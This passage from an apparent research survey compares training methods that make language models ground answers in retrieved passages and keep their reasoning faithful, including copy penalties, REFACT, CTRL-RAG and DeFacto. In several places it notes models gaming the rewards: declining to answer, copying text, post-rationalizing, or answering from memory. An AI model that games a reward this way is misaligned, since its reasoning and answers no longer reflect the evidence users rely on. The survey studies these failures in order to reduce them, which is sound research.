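| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
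| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The two penalties reduced copying, but the model still avoided unsupported sentences in other ways, such as declining to answer. Pham and colleagues propose crediting only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question and that the passages support. They also reward each sentence separately, because the usual method rewards every sentence in a good answer, including the copied ones. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the model's own sentences typically fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

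A long copied passage almost certainly came from the prompt, so copying makes the text depend more on the evidence. The result resembles a shallow chain of thought that is faithful to its source but not very helpful. The improved reward favours more useful answers, but it still measures only whether the passages agree with the answer, so a sentence written from memory earns full credit if a passage happens to support it.

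### Restating facts while reasoning

REFACT trains models to restate source facts in their chains of thought. Jin and colleagues had a larger model write example chains from questions and the supporting facts that people had marked, then hid the relevant passages in unrelated novels and journal articles. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate these chains, then trained them further with four rewards. The rewards were for following the format, answering correctly, restating text that appears among the marked facts (traceability), and restating facts that are enough for another model to answer the question (answerability).

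The answerability reward seems to matter more than the traceability reward. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 56.0 on a benchmark of long documents. Training it with rewards for format and correct answers raised the score to 57.5. Adding the traceability reward lowered it to 56.5, and adding the answerability reward as well raised it to 58.4. REFACT also restated about 7 facts per chain instead of 22, and its restatements overlapped more with the evidence people marked.

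None of the four rewards requires the answer to depend on the restated facts. Answerability shows only that another model can answer the question from those facts. A test in which the passages contradict what the model learned in training gives better evidence of dependence. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model still gave the memorised answer. CARE, an earlier method, trains models to retrieve evidence within their reasoning.

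| Questions | Before training | CARE | REFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 20.8% | 14.6% | 13.1% |
| Several facts | 22.3% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| Several conflicting facts | 15.8% | 12.8% | 11.7% |

Training therefore made the answers follow the passages more often, even though no reward targeted this directly. Most of the improvement also appeared with CARE, so it isn't specific to REFACT's rewards. The models still answered from memory instead of the passage in roughly one case in eight to one in five. The test doesn't show that the improvement came through the restated facts, because the model could still read the passage when it answered. Changing a restated fact while leaving the passage unchanged would test which of them the answer depends on.

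### Rewarding dependence itself

A few methods train on the effect of removing evidence. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) rewards a response according to how much more likely the supporting documents make it. A model that answers from memory would give its response a similar probability without the documents, so it would receive little reward. Training is therefore much less likely to reward post-rationalization by accident. The reward could encourage copying, though, because a passage's exact wording is very unlikely without the passage, even when the fact in it is well known.

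Chan and colleagues train directly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their model reads the full text, and a second component, the extractor, learns to mark the words that matter:

total loss = task error + a × (faithfulness error) + b × (difference from human marks)

The weights a and b set the balance. The faithfulness error is large when comprehensiveness is low or the sufficiency score is high. Unlike a select-then-predict model, this model can use the whole text, so there is no guarantee that the unmarked words didn't affect its answer. It might also learn to become less confident whenever words are missing. Removing the same number of random words would reveal this.

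*DeFacto* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. During training, the correct answer is "Unknown" when the region containing the evidence is masked. A model that guesses from the question or general knowledge gets this wrong. The training data also includes images with random regions masked, which should stop the model from answering "Unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

These methods make the answer depend on the input, but not necessarily on the written reasoning. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy's video study addresses this with a loss that penalises right answers from corrupted chains. However, this loss would also penalise a model for detecting a mistake in its reasoning and recovering the right answer from the evidence.
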